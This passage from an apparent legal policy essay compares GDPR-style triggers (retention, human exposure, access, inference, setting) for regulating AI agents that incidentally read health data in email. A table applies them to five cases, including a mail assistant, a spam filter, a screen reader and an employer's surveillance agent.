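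The GDPR already scales many duties to risk, but Article 9, its rule on health data, applies in the same way to a register of patients and to one sentence that passes through a context window. A new statute could allow software to read sensitive details incidentally during a task that the mailbox's owner requested, provided the company keeps no copy, doesn't try to infer more, and passes nothing on. A company that met these conditions would have lighter duties but would still be subject to the law. It would have to prove that it met them, which means accounting for caches, logs and traces.

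Critics of graded duties point out that companies often assess their own risk and tend to find it low. This is a fair complaint about rules that rely on a general assessment of risk. It applies less to rules triggered by a list of specific events, because a regulator can check whether a company stored a file or sent data to a third party. A company might also split one intrusive process into many small steps that each look harmless, so the statute should require companies to judge the agent's run as a whole.

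Smaller firms may find a scheme with several levels harder to follow than a single rule. The lightest level must therefore be simple enough that the maker of a spam filter can comply with a page of text and sensible security.

### Five cases

The table assumes that a mail provider runs the spam filter on its servers and that the screen reader runs on its user's own computer. The employer's agent reads all staff mail for signs of illness and gives a manager people's names. Maya's run leaves no copy. In the last case, a company collects what its agent reads to train a model. Posner and Kerr favour the "human exposure" test.

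| Case | Retention | Human exposure | Access | Inference | Setting | Growing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's run | Not covered | Only "Thursday" | Covered | Possibly, but hard to prove | Fits the two friends' emails, doubtful for the other 13 senders' | Light, with a narrow search and nothing about health sent out |
| Spam filter | Not covered unless it learns from the messages | Not covered | Covered | Arguably, since it labels senders | Fits | Very light |
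| Screen reader | Not covered | Covered, since a person hears the text | Covered, unless the user or maker is exempt | Not covered | Fits | None for private use |
| Employer's agent | Only the alerts, if anyone saves them | Covered | Covered | Covered | Does not fit | Heaviest, with a ban as the likely starting point |
| Reading for training | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered at first | Does not fit | Heavy, with fresh permission |

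The employer's agent is the most harmful of the five, and a retention trigger would mostly miss it, because the agent could alert the manager on screen or give the affected staff fewer shifts without leaving a file. An inference trigger handles that case well but misses the training set, which the Irish regulator has already objected to. A human exposure trigger gives an odd result, because the screen reader is the only one of the first three tools whose purpose is to present other people's words to a person. To fix this, a lawmaker would have to add that this person is the one the sender was writing to, which already requires a judgement about the setting.

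The access trigger covers all five cases but doesn't rank them. Maya's assistant and the employer's agent both start with a model reading a mailbox, and an inspector who saw only that step could not tell them apart. But the employer set out to learn who was ill, while Maya's assistant was only looking for a free evening. Duties that treat the two differently have to depend on the purpose the company set beforehand and on what its software does with the text afterwards.
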